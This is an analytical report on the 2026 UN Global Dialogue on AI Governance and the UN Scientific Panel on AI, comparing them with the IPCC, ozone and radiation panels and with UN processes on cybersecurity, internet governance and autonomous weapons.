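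| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape who benefits; closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; making governance approaches work together | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone; the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" |
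| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI |

In the third row, a cluster on safe AI led to an area of convergence about cooperation and the value of the UN. The words "safe" and "safety" don't appear in any of the four areas, and neither do frontier AI, testing, incident reporting or human oversight. The nearest equivalents are a general reference to weighing risks and the passage on children.

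In his closing speech, Tammsaar said that participants in the safety session had discussed a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. He and López may have left these out of the areas of convergence because too few states supported them, in which case the omission would be accurate. Whatever the reason, the next co-chairs have no agreed starting point on safety.

Five civil society coalitions had asked for the summary to include "red lines", according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. These would prohibit biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. None of these prohibitions is among the summary's areas of convergence. The request was ambitious for a document that only describes a discussion, and lethal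 uses are largely outside the Dialogue's mandate.

The co-chairs' summary is not binding, because no state negotiated or adopted it. A government that disagrees with the co-chairs' judgement of what they heard can ignore the summary.

López and Tammsaar's finding on human rights shows how much can depend on that judgement. They listed human rights as an area of convergence, but Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared written statements from the meeting and concluded that human rights divide governments. Their comparison appeared in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law, while the statements from the G77, Japan and Türkiye didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

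Both could be partly right. A government that leaves human rights out of a short speech doesn't necessarily oppose them, and Indonesia, which belongs to the G77, said in its speech that human rights must remain at the heart of AI governance. Negotiating a text would have shown whether the governments that didn't mention human rights would accept the wording, but the Dialogue produced only a summary.

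The Geneva meeting belongs on the second of the scale's five steps, regular discussion. Costa Rica made the proposal closest to the third step, common standards or commitments, when it suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that states could achieve this by agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate AI in several languages. States did not adopt these measures in Geneva, although they are inexpensive and a country loses little by adopting them.

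### How observers judged it

An article on EJIL: Talk! argues that the Dialogue could connect existing efforts, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, without replacing them. Governments could compare their rules there, argue about them and, where it makes sense, make them compatible. Dialogue would then be a form of governance, because states could bring their rules closer without signing a treaty. This is plausible, and the UN has few other means. But it depends on governments responding to one another. The article warns that a dialogue has to be more than "concurrent monologues", and much of the Geneva programme consisted of prepared speeches.

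They think governments are most likely to make actual commitments on universal access to AI technology and on each country's ability to set conditions on that access. Nearly every government in Geneva could support such commitments, which would also keep the Dialogue at some distance from the dangers of frontier AI. They also found that governments' statements contained very little about where states could act to stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

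Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, thinks governments' lack of a shared aim for AI is a deeper problem than format. Democracies and autocracies have long fought over privacy and censorship online, but the people who built the internet agreed that any network should be able to connect to any other. With AI, some governments want faster growth, while others want strategic advantage or tighter limits. In his view, they cannot design institutions until they decide what those institutions are for.

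The comparison is useful, but states probably need less of a shared purpose than it implies. Two governments can use the same form to report an AI incident even if one wants to speed AI up and the other wants to slow it down. The lack of a shared purpose matters much more for limits on frontier AI.

Komaitis also accuses the organisers of confusing consultation with collaboration, since companies and civil society could speak but did not share in decisions. He quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who complained that some major frontier developers were absent. Their absence seriously weakens a forum on AI risks, because these companies hold much of the evidence and would have to carry out most safety measures. Komaitis is less convincing when he writes that developing countries' concerns remained largely disconnected from the main discussions. Ministers repeatedly raised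 computing power, skills and infrastructure in the plenary, and the co-chairs treated these subjects as a separate area of convergence.

Chatham House is more concerned with the gap between countries. Advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China, so most other governments must choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that they can download. The Dialogue cannot close this gap or impose limits on either country, but Chatham House expects it to help the others by linking existing initiatives and providing "translation keys" between different countries' rules. It calls this approach the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which in the programme was a 90-minute session on the second afternoon. It also compares the approach to the bodies that deal with climate science, aviation and health. That comparison is mostly aspirational, since the aviation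 and health bodies rest on treaties and have permanent staffs.

There is also a practical case for being patient with the Dialogue. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when other channels for cooperation are shrinking. The main difficulty, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), is that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. If the more than 160 delegations had tried to negotiate limits on frontier AI at the first meeting, they would very likely have failed. The difficulty of agreeing will be a weaker excuse in 2027, when states are due to reach some agreement.

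### Preparations for May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026. South Korea hosted an AI safety summit in 2024 and has a large AI industry. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a Caribbean state of around 50,000 people and depends on technology from abroad.

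The UN's digital office, which Gill leads, will take over coordination of the secretariat from ITU and UNESCO. Guterres, who promoted the Dialogue for years, leaves office at the end of December. Chatham House points out that his successor could give the Dialogue less priority but cannot abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it.

Williams and Cha will have the Geneva summary and the Panel's next annual report to work from. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to use the Panel's work to guide both their consultations and the meeting itself. At the close in Geneva, Tammsaar had passed on a challenge to come to the next meeting with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles.

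Williams and Cha have 199 days between their appointment and the opening in New York, which is less time than their predecessors had. By Tammsaar's count, his and López's teams worked on the first Dialogue for 249 days. Williams and Cha must also lead the consultations in which states try to reach "common understandings".

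## What makes governments trust and use a scientific panel?

Several ministers spoke in Geneva without mentioning the Scientific Panel's report. They had only a few days to read it, but that may not fully explain their silence. Governments have ignored some scientific assessments that they had years to study and acted quickly on others. In studies from the early 2000s, David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues compared assessments of climate change, acid rain, water supplies and other environmental problems to find out why. They found that an assessment was more likely to influence decisions if its intended users saw it as relevant, credible and fair.

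### Relevance, credibility and fairness

An assessment is relevant if it answers a question that a government faces, in time for the decision. It is credible if its evidence and reasoning meet scientific standards. It is fair, or "legitimate" in the researchers' term, if its authors considered the interests and values of the people affected and treated opposing views evenly. Users judge these qualities for themselves, so governments can disagree about whether the same report is credible or fair.

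Improving an assessment in one respect often harms it in another. If ministers choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that the ministers also dictated the answers. A panel of only leading frontier AI specialists would have deep expertise, but most of its members would come from a few companies in two countries. Adding authors and reviewers from elsewhere would make the panel fairer, but it would also delay the panel's reports and make them less relevant.

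Governments stressed different qualities when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Britain emphasised independence and scientific rigour, China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue", and Iran insisted that developing countries must have a voice. Britain was mostly asking for credibility, China for relevance and Iran for fairness. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them.

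The research consists mainly of case studies, and a government may call a panel credible because it already likes the conclusions. The test is therefore probably better at explaining why a report failed than at predicting that one will succeed.

### How the climate panel works

The climate panel, or IPCC, involves governments at almost every stage, but leaves the writing to scientists.

1. **Outline.** Experts propose an outline for the report, and member governments agree on it.
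2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. A bureau, which governments elect, selects the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and gender.
3. **Drafting.** The authors assess published research. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that they settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting, and use fixed terms for any uncertainty that remains. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%.
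4. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000.
5. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary line by line, with the authors in the room, until nobody objects. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report.
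6. **Acceptance.** Governments accept the full report without editing its text.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, because its own delegates accepted every sentence. It also gives each delegation something close to a veto. The authors can keep false statements out of the summary, but they cannot stop governments from removing accurate material. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, although the data stayed in the full report.

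The IPCC was much faster at the start. It held its first session in November 1988 and completed its first report in August 1990. The report stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the planet. But it said measurements were unlikely to show the effect unequivocally for another decade or more. Even so, in December 1990 the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty, and in May 1992 states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

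The report gave negotiators an agreed starting point, and many of them represented governments that had helped produce it. An environment summit already scheduled for June 1992 in Rio de Janeiro also encouraged agreement, because states wanted something to sign there. The convention they signed aimed to prevent dangerous climate change but set no binding limit on any country's emissions.

Bommasani points out that each of the IPCC's six assessment reports has been closely tied to international climate policy, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. However, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about 60% higher than in 1990. At the 2018 climate conference, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report that the conference had requested three years earlier. In January 2026 the American government announced that it would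 leave both the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but they cannot settle which country should give up coal first or who should pay. Limits on frontier AI would raise the same kind of dispute, however good the Panel's evidence was.

### Ozone and radiation

Governments have been more receptive to scientists who assess the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, and its members must review those limits at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. If they cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all members. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to phase them out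 by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

The ozone experts wrote for people who already had to make a decision and had the power to make it. The problem was also simpler than AI, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. Engineers from the affected industries sat on the panel that assessed technology, which helped because they knew which substitutes worked.

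The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is probably the more useful precedent, because it had no treaty to serve. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public. Governments sent it measurements of fallout, from which its scientists estimated doses and effects on health. Some governments had supported the committee partly to deflect calls for an immediate end to the tests, but its reports of 1958 and 1962 strengthened the scientific case for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

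The committee still cannot tell governments what to do, but other organisations rely on its estimates. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a non-governmental body, uses them to recommend dose limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency turns these limits into safety standards that many governments copy into law. The Scientific Panel could find similar users among the organisations that write AI standards and the government institutes that test models. Both need regular technical evidence and can use it without waiting for 193 states to agree.

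| Body | Who chooses the experts | Government role in the text | Interval | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau elected by governments, from nominations | Comments on drafts; approves summaries line by line | Six to seven years | Climate negotiators and ministries |
| Ozone assessment panels | Mostly the panels' co-chairs, whom the treaty's members appoint | No line-by-line approval | At least every four years | Treaty members, who must review the limits |
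| Radiation committee | Its member states, originally 15 and now 31 | Scientists named by those states agree on it | Yearly account to the Assembly; major studies as they are ready | Radiation protection bodies |
| Scientific Panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes; the Assembly appoints | None | One year, with briefs in between | The Global Dialogue; nobody has to respond |

### Government approval

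Governments have no right to approve or change the Scientific Panel's reports. This was a sensible choice, given that the United States voted against the Panel's membership. Under the IPCC's rule of line-by-line government approval, American delegates could have objected to any sentence in the summary about loss of control or the market power of American companies, and delayed the rest until the authors gave way.

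The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings as its own. The Panel could partly address this without giving anyone a veto by copying only the IPCC's review stage. Governments would comment on a draft, and the authors would publish their replies and make the final decisions. The Panel's sessions with the General Assembly don't yet provide this kind of review. At the first one, on 19 June 2026, delegates questioned the co-chairs about a report that would not come out for another 12 days, and the EU had to ask what the report's main conclusions were.

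### Choice of members

The limit of two members per nationality gives the United States and China the same number of seats as Germany. Yet the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to figures from the Panel's report cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists nobody who works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and both Americans are university professors. The limit makes the Panel fairer, but it has also left the Panel with little direct experience of how the leading American companies train their models.

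The trade-off between regional balance and expertise is harder for the Panel than for the IPCC, where a small elected bureau manages the work and hundreds of other scientists write. The Panel's 40 members choose the topics, write the text and agree on it, so each seat has to serve both aims. Outside contributors would help. In June Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult experts and other groups, but he did not commit to it.

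### How the members work

The members had to set their own procedures, which Bengio described to the Assembly in June, according to the United Nations transcript. Members ranked the seven working groups by how much they could contribute to each. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. All 40 members met weekly. An editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group also met weekly, and its meetings were open to everyone.

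This is an unusually open way to work, at least for the members. It also resembles what diplomats and experts recommended at a meeting in February, which the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises. They thought successful panels needed a small core writing team with real authority, structured contributions from a wider group, and clear procedures for handling comments. By April the Panel had such a team, but apparently not clear procedures for comments. One of the meeting's hosts, Jihoon Cha, will now co-chair the second Global Dialogue.

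Ressa told the Assembly that any panel member could challenge wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a passage. She said this dissent "stays visible", but the July report rarely shows it. Participants at the UN Foundation's meeting had warned that panels can claim too little because they are uncertain, or can overstate their certainty. They recommended that panels state disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them.

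The IPCC's fixed terms for probability would be hard to apply to the most serious AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail and assigning a probability to each. General-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, so nobody can make a complete list of the ways it can fail. The Panel could still state how strong it considers the evidence for each finding, and publish the range of its members' estimates where they differ. If 40 members gave estimates ranging from 1% to 30%, for example, a minister would learn more from seeing that range than from a sentence all 40 could accept.

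### Members from AI companies

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The UN's list includes members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Among the other members, Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, the Russian bank that Ukraine objected to. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a research laboratory.

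Panel members who work for companies know things that university researchers can't easily find out, as the engineers on the ozone panel did. But they also have a financial interest in some of the subjects the Panel studies, and may find it hard to criticise their employers. Oweke notes that some of the American companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

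The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says the Panel's advice is kept impartial because members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. It does not explain who examines the disclosures or when a member must stay out of a discussion. It does say that the UN secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

In June, the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice and how it kept members' employers out of its internal deliberations. Ressa answered questions about independence at the end of the session by naming four safeguards: a balanced membership, members serving as individuals, collective drafting, and continued contact with every region. None of these covers what a member with a conflict of interest should do.

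Collective drafting offers some protection against misleading claims, because a company employee who wanted to insert one would have to get it past 39 colleagues. It protects less against omissions. The Panel includes only findings with broad consensus, so a few determined members might be able to keep one out.

Other scientific bodies go further. Tucker and colleagues report that the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and that a standing committee at the IPCC reviews confidential declarations. They want the Panel to publish every member's declaration and create a committee that can exclude members from particular discussions. This seems the best solution. A Google employee could help write about medical AI, for example, but would leave when the Panel discussed whether Google and its rivals had too much power.

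The UN's Panel only assesses evidence, so it has more reason than the EU's scientific panel to keep industry expertise and manage the conflicts of interest. The EU's panel helps to enforce the AI Act, and the EU (2025) adopted the principle that its experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That is reasonable for people who may trigger an investigation into a company. A complete ban on current company employees would be simpler than managing conflicts, but it would miss some of them, such as those of academics who depend on industry grants.

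### Breadth of subject

When the Panel first met, Guterres called its mandate "intentionally broad". The members divided the mandate into seven domains, an average of about six people and six pages of the July report per domain. By contrast, the ozone experts and the radiation experts each had a single subject.

Covering many subjects makes the Panel fairer, because a government that cares little about frontier AI can still find something useful on farming or languages. It also brings more requests than 40 part-time experts can meet. In June the EU alone suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from education to malicious use by non-state groups, while developing countries asked about financing, technology transfer and jobs. If the Panel tries to satisfy everyone, each subject will get a few pages of material that specialists already know. It would do better to cover two or three subjects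 in depth each year and explain how it chose them.

### Access to company data

Governments gave the radiation committee their own measurements, and climate scientists can use public records of temperature and rainfall. But companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI, and the Panel cannot require them to share it. For example, if OpenAI and Hugging Face had not disclosed their security breach, the Panel would have had little to assess in its September brief.

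The EU's scientific panel can ask the European Commission to use its powers under the AI Act to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model. No UN office has that power over companies, so the UN Panel depends on voluntary access. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, call for independent evaluation and "tiered" disclosure. For example, a trusted evaluator might see detailed test results while the public saw a summary. This could help protect company secrets and information that is dangerous to publish, such as how a model helped to plan an attack.

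Voluntary disclosure still lets a company choose what the Panel sees. The Panel could discourage companies from refusing by publishing a list of what it requested and who provided it. This would probably fit its mandate, since the Panel would be reporting a fact about the evidence without recommending a policy.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

METR, the organisation that investigated the OpenAI breach, also measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that agents can complete about half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. In early 2026, METR estimated that the length agents could handle had doubled roughly every 130 days since 2023. Since 2019, the doubling time was about seven months.

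Suppose that agents can handle a one-hour task on the day a panel stops collecting evidence, and that the length of task they can handle doubles every 130 days. That is about 2.8 doublings a year, so a year later they could handle a task about seven times as long (2<sup>2.8</sup>). Six years would bring almost 17 doublings.

| If the length doubles every | After one year | After six years |
|---|---|---|
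| 130 days | 7 hours | More than 100,000 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | About 1,250 hours |

A person working full-time would need over 50 years to work 100,000 hours. That figure is not a forecast, because a trend this steep may not last six years and the tasks cover only software. But even at the slower rate, the length of task agents can do would grow from one hour to more than seven months of full-time work over the same six years. A report published on the IPCC's present cycle would therefore be useless as a guide to current AI systems. A yearly report would also be wrong about what agents can do, but a careful reader could allow for the error.

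The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is right to report yearly, though that may be too slow for AI capabilities. The figures in the July report ran through May 2026, so they will be a year old when governments meet in New York in May 2027. The Panel's thematic briefs are quicker, and it released the first about two months after the incident it examined. Other subjects change more slowly than capabilities. A good study of how chatbots affect children's learning may be useful for years, so the Panel doesn't need to revise every chapter equally often.

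Speed also conflicts with the Panel's insistence on broad consensus. Ressa told reporters that the report covered "a field that changes faster than any of us can write about", according to The National. Experts have had the least time to examine and agree on the newest evidence, so a strict consensus rule will tend to exclude it. A separate, clearly labelled section for early, disputed findings would let readers see them without mistaking them for settled science.

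### A duty to respond

The Panel must present its findings at every Global Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, but no government or company has to respond to them. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, must review their limits after each assessment. Some national bodies have a weaker form of this requirement. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament each year on the government's progress, and the government must publish a response, though ministers can reject the committee's advice.

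In Geneva, governments could praise the Panel, ignore it or use its warnings to support what they already wanted. The consultations on "common understandings" before the next Dialogue give them a better chance to respond to the Panel's work, though they could reach an agreement without using it.

### Rival designs for an AI panel

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, proposed a design that would have given governments a much larger role (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states to approve the experts and the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write that report. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and development, and each would publish every six months.

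Their proposal addresses the IPCC's veto problem. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require two-thirds of the council, so one hostile government could not block the report. Governments would also have a stake in the result, which they lack under the present Panel.

However, if the G77 voted together, it could rewrite any passage over the objections of the experts and every other state. It has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so a proportional share of the council's 40 seats would be about 28, and a two-thirds majority needs only 27. The whole report would also need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. Morse and colleagues hoped that elections would leave room for the leading AI countries, but two or three extra seats would not change the balance much. During the negotiations, the richer states opposed any channel for government influence,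 so they would almost certainly have rejected the council.

The proposal's approach to industry is more persuasive. It would bar current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. A separate industry council would meet at least three times a year to share information and comment on drafts. The panel could then use much of the expertise that companies have, while people who do not work for them would control the final text.

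Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, would start with scientists instead of governments. He wants NeurIPS, a leading annual conference on AI research, to organise the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. He argues that many people produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it well, but nobody has a proper process for turning it into agreement. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and AI researchers already respect it. He doubts that the AI summits could do this, because they are too political. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, discussed the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, but her successor, JD Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

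A consensus from NeurIPS would be highly credible on technical questions, such as whether developers can reliably detect deception in a model, but less so on jobs or children's rights, where machine-learning researchers have no special authority. Governments would not take part, and many developing countries would probably see another group of outsiders making judgements for them. Bommasani admits that visas keep some researchers away and that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, though he thinks it can manage the conflicts of interest. Writing before the UN's Panel existed, he also warns that competing efforts could make consensus harder to reach. NeurIPS would probably be more useful if it told the Panel where researchers agree on technical questions, and the Panel could then explain to governments why the answers matter.

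The AI Policy Lab (2025) at Umeå University in Sweden, where Tucker and colleagues work, made a smaller proposal for flexible working groups, with a separate scientific board to oversee the panel and review its work. Such a board would have had a good chance of catching the mistakes in the July report. It would give governments no control over the findings and would cost far less than a council of states. The resolution already allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally, so its members could arrange a similar review before publishing their first full annual report in 2027.

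## When have UN study groups become lasting forums?

A scientific panel can win governments' trust without giving them a place to make agreements. The UN's work on cybersecurity, the internet, autonomous weapons and outer space also began with people who could only study and report. Three of these efforts led to permanent bodies, but only the outer space effort led to a treaty, which took a little over eight years. The talks on autonomous weapons have produced neither a permanent body nor a treaty in more than twelve years.

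Lasting is therefore different from growing. A forum lasts if states keep renewing it, and grows if it moves up the five-step scale from discussion towards commitments, monitoring and consequences.

### Cybersecurity

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications*. The first group of governmental experts, from 15 states, began work in 2004 and ended the next year without a report. Its members could not agree on how to describe the military use of cyberspace, or on whether "information security" covered what people say online as well as the networks that carry it.

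Later groups did better, agreeing on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. In 2013, experts from the United States, Russia and China all accepted that international law applies in cyberspace. The 20-member group of 2015 added 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. The 2015 experts left room for more norms over time, according to a draft by the UN Open-ended Working Group (2020), but states have not yet added any.

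In December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. That same month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Other governments could cite the norms as a standard, but there was no penalty for breaking them.

The next group, of 25 experts, failed to agree on a report in June 2017, even though WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers in British hospitals, had spread around the world a month earlier. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that states could respond to cyberattacks with countermeasures and in self-defence, and that the laws of war applied. Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace.

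The General Assembly restarted the process in 2018 when it voted for both a Russian proposal for an open-ended working group that every state could join and a US proposal for another group of 25 experts. Both groups finished in 2021 with consensus reports, as the UN Open-ended Working Group (2025) records, and both endorsed the norms of 2015, which avoided the obvious danger of two competing sets of rules. The open group was important because most states had never had a seat in the expert groups and could now accept the norms for themselves.

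A second open-ended group worked from 2021 to 2025, continuing after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Governments set up a directory of officials to contact during an incident and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes it as the first permanent UN structure for cybersecurity as a matter of international security. It holds two week-long sessions a year and a review conference every five years, and it takes all decisions by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026).

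The Global Mechanism started in March 2026 with an argument about who would lead its two thematic groups. The chair, from El Salvador, wanted to appoint the leaders after consulting states. The EU, Egypt, Senegal and others supported her, while Russia, Iran and China insisted that all states approve each appointment. At the first full session in July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* explains that most states see no need for a new binding instrument. The thematic groups are due to first meet on 7–11 December 2026.

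States put off several harder decisions to get a permanent body. They did not adopt a checklist for applying the norms, and they deferred a proposed UN fund for training and equipment. They also kept a rule that lets a single state object to the accreditation of most companies. More than two decades after the first experts met, states have voluntary norms, a contact directory and a permanent forum, but no one checks whether they follow the norms.

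### Internet governance

The Internet Governance Forum grew out of a dispute over who should oversee the internet's system of names and addresses. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, ran the system under a contract with the American government, but many other governments wanted a say. When governments could not agree at the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003, they asked the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a working group.

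Annan appointed 40 people from governments, companies and civil society. In 2005 they agreed on a definition of internet governance and recommended an open forum, but they could only offer four alternative models for oversight. Governments accepted the forum at the summit's second meeting, in Tunis that November, and left ICANN's position largely as it was. They gave the new Internet Governance Forum no oversight role and no power to make binding decisions.

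The Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Anyone can attend, nobody votes, and an advisory group that includes companies and civil society helps plan the programme. Its mandate was temporary at first, but states renewed it in 2010 and 2015 and made it permanent in December 2025, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

The General Assembly made that decision by consensus in resolution 80/173, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Some states were unhappy with other parts of the text, and India thought the whole text was not ambitious enough, but nobody asked for a vote. CircleID's *A small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* treats this as a reason to celebrate. Governments asked for an internal task force on how to pay for digital development, and it will report in 2027. The next high-level review is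 not until 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

The Internet Governance Project's *The UN swallows the IGF* (2025) is less enthusiastic. It describes the forum's new status as the only notable result of the review, and its title suggests a worry that making the forum a permanent UN body will give governments more influence over it at the expense of other participants.

The forum helped people meet and compare policies, and it inspired many national and regional versions. It did not settle the dispute that led to its creation. The American government gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, after engineers, companies, governments and civil society groups had worked out a new arrangement through ICANN's own processes. Discussion at the forum may have made this easier. The forum's lack of power probably helped it survive, because no government had much reason to close it.

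### Autonomous weapons

In April 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN investigator on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Campaigners then urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, to hold talks, according to the Arms Control Association. Governments had a reason to prefer this convention to the General Assembly, because any party to it can block a decision, whereas the Assembly decides by majority. The Carnegie Council thinks this power to block was clearly important to them.

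Experts first met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons for four days in May 2014. UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reproduces the mandate, which required the chair to report on the discussions "under his own responsibility". The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue report in much the same way. After two more such meetings, states set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to all states, international organisations and campaign groups, despite its name.

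The CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed on substantive reports in 2017 and 2018, and states endorsed its 11 guiding principles in 2019. Two of the principles are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them (paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). The principles mostly applied existing law and did not ban any new weapons.

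The group then failed to agree on a substantive report in its 2020 round of talks and again in 2021. Chairs published their own summaries, and the next agreed report, in 2022, was short. In 2023, states got around their main dispute, whether to make new law, by telling the experts to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. They agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and ways to reduce risks. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records differing views of the report. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the text "a monumental result". Austria's delegate also valued it, but complained that a few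 delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a place for discussion.

By then, support for negotiations had grown quickly. In one week in early 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

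The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 states had backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The parties gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

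The consensus rule allowed a few states to hold out against a hundred, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Under the same rule, parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely. The leading military powers could give up those lasers fairly easily, but they see much larger advantages in autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want more freedom to build autonomous weapons.

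States that want a ban could negotiate one without its opponents. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did so in 1997 and 2008, after talks under this convention had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so the bans do not bind some of the most important armies.

### Outer space

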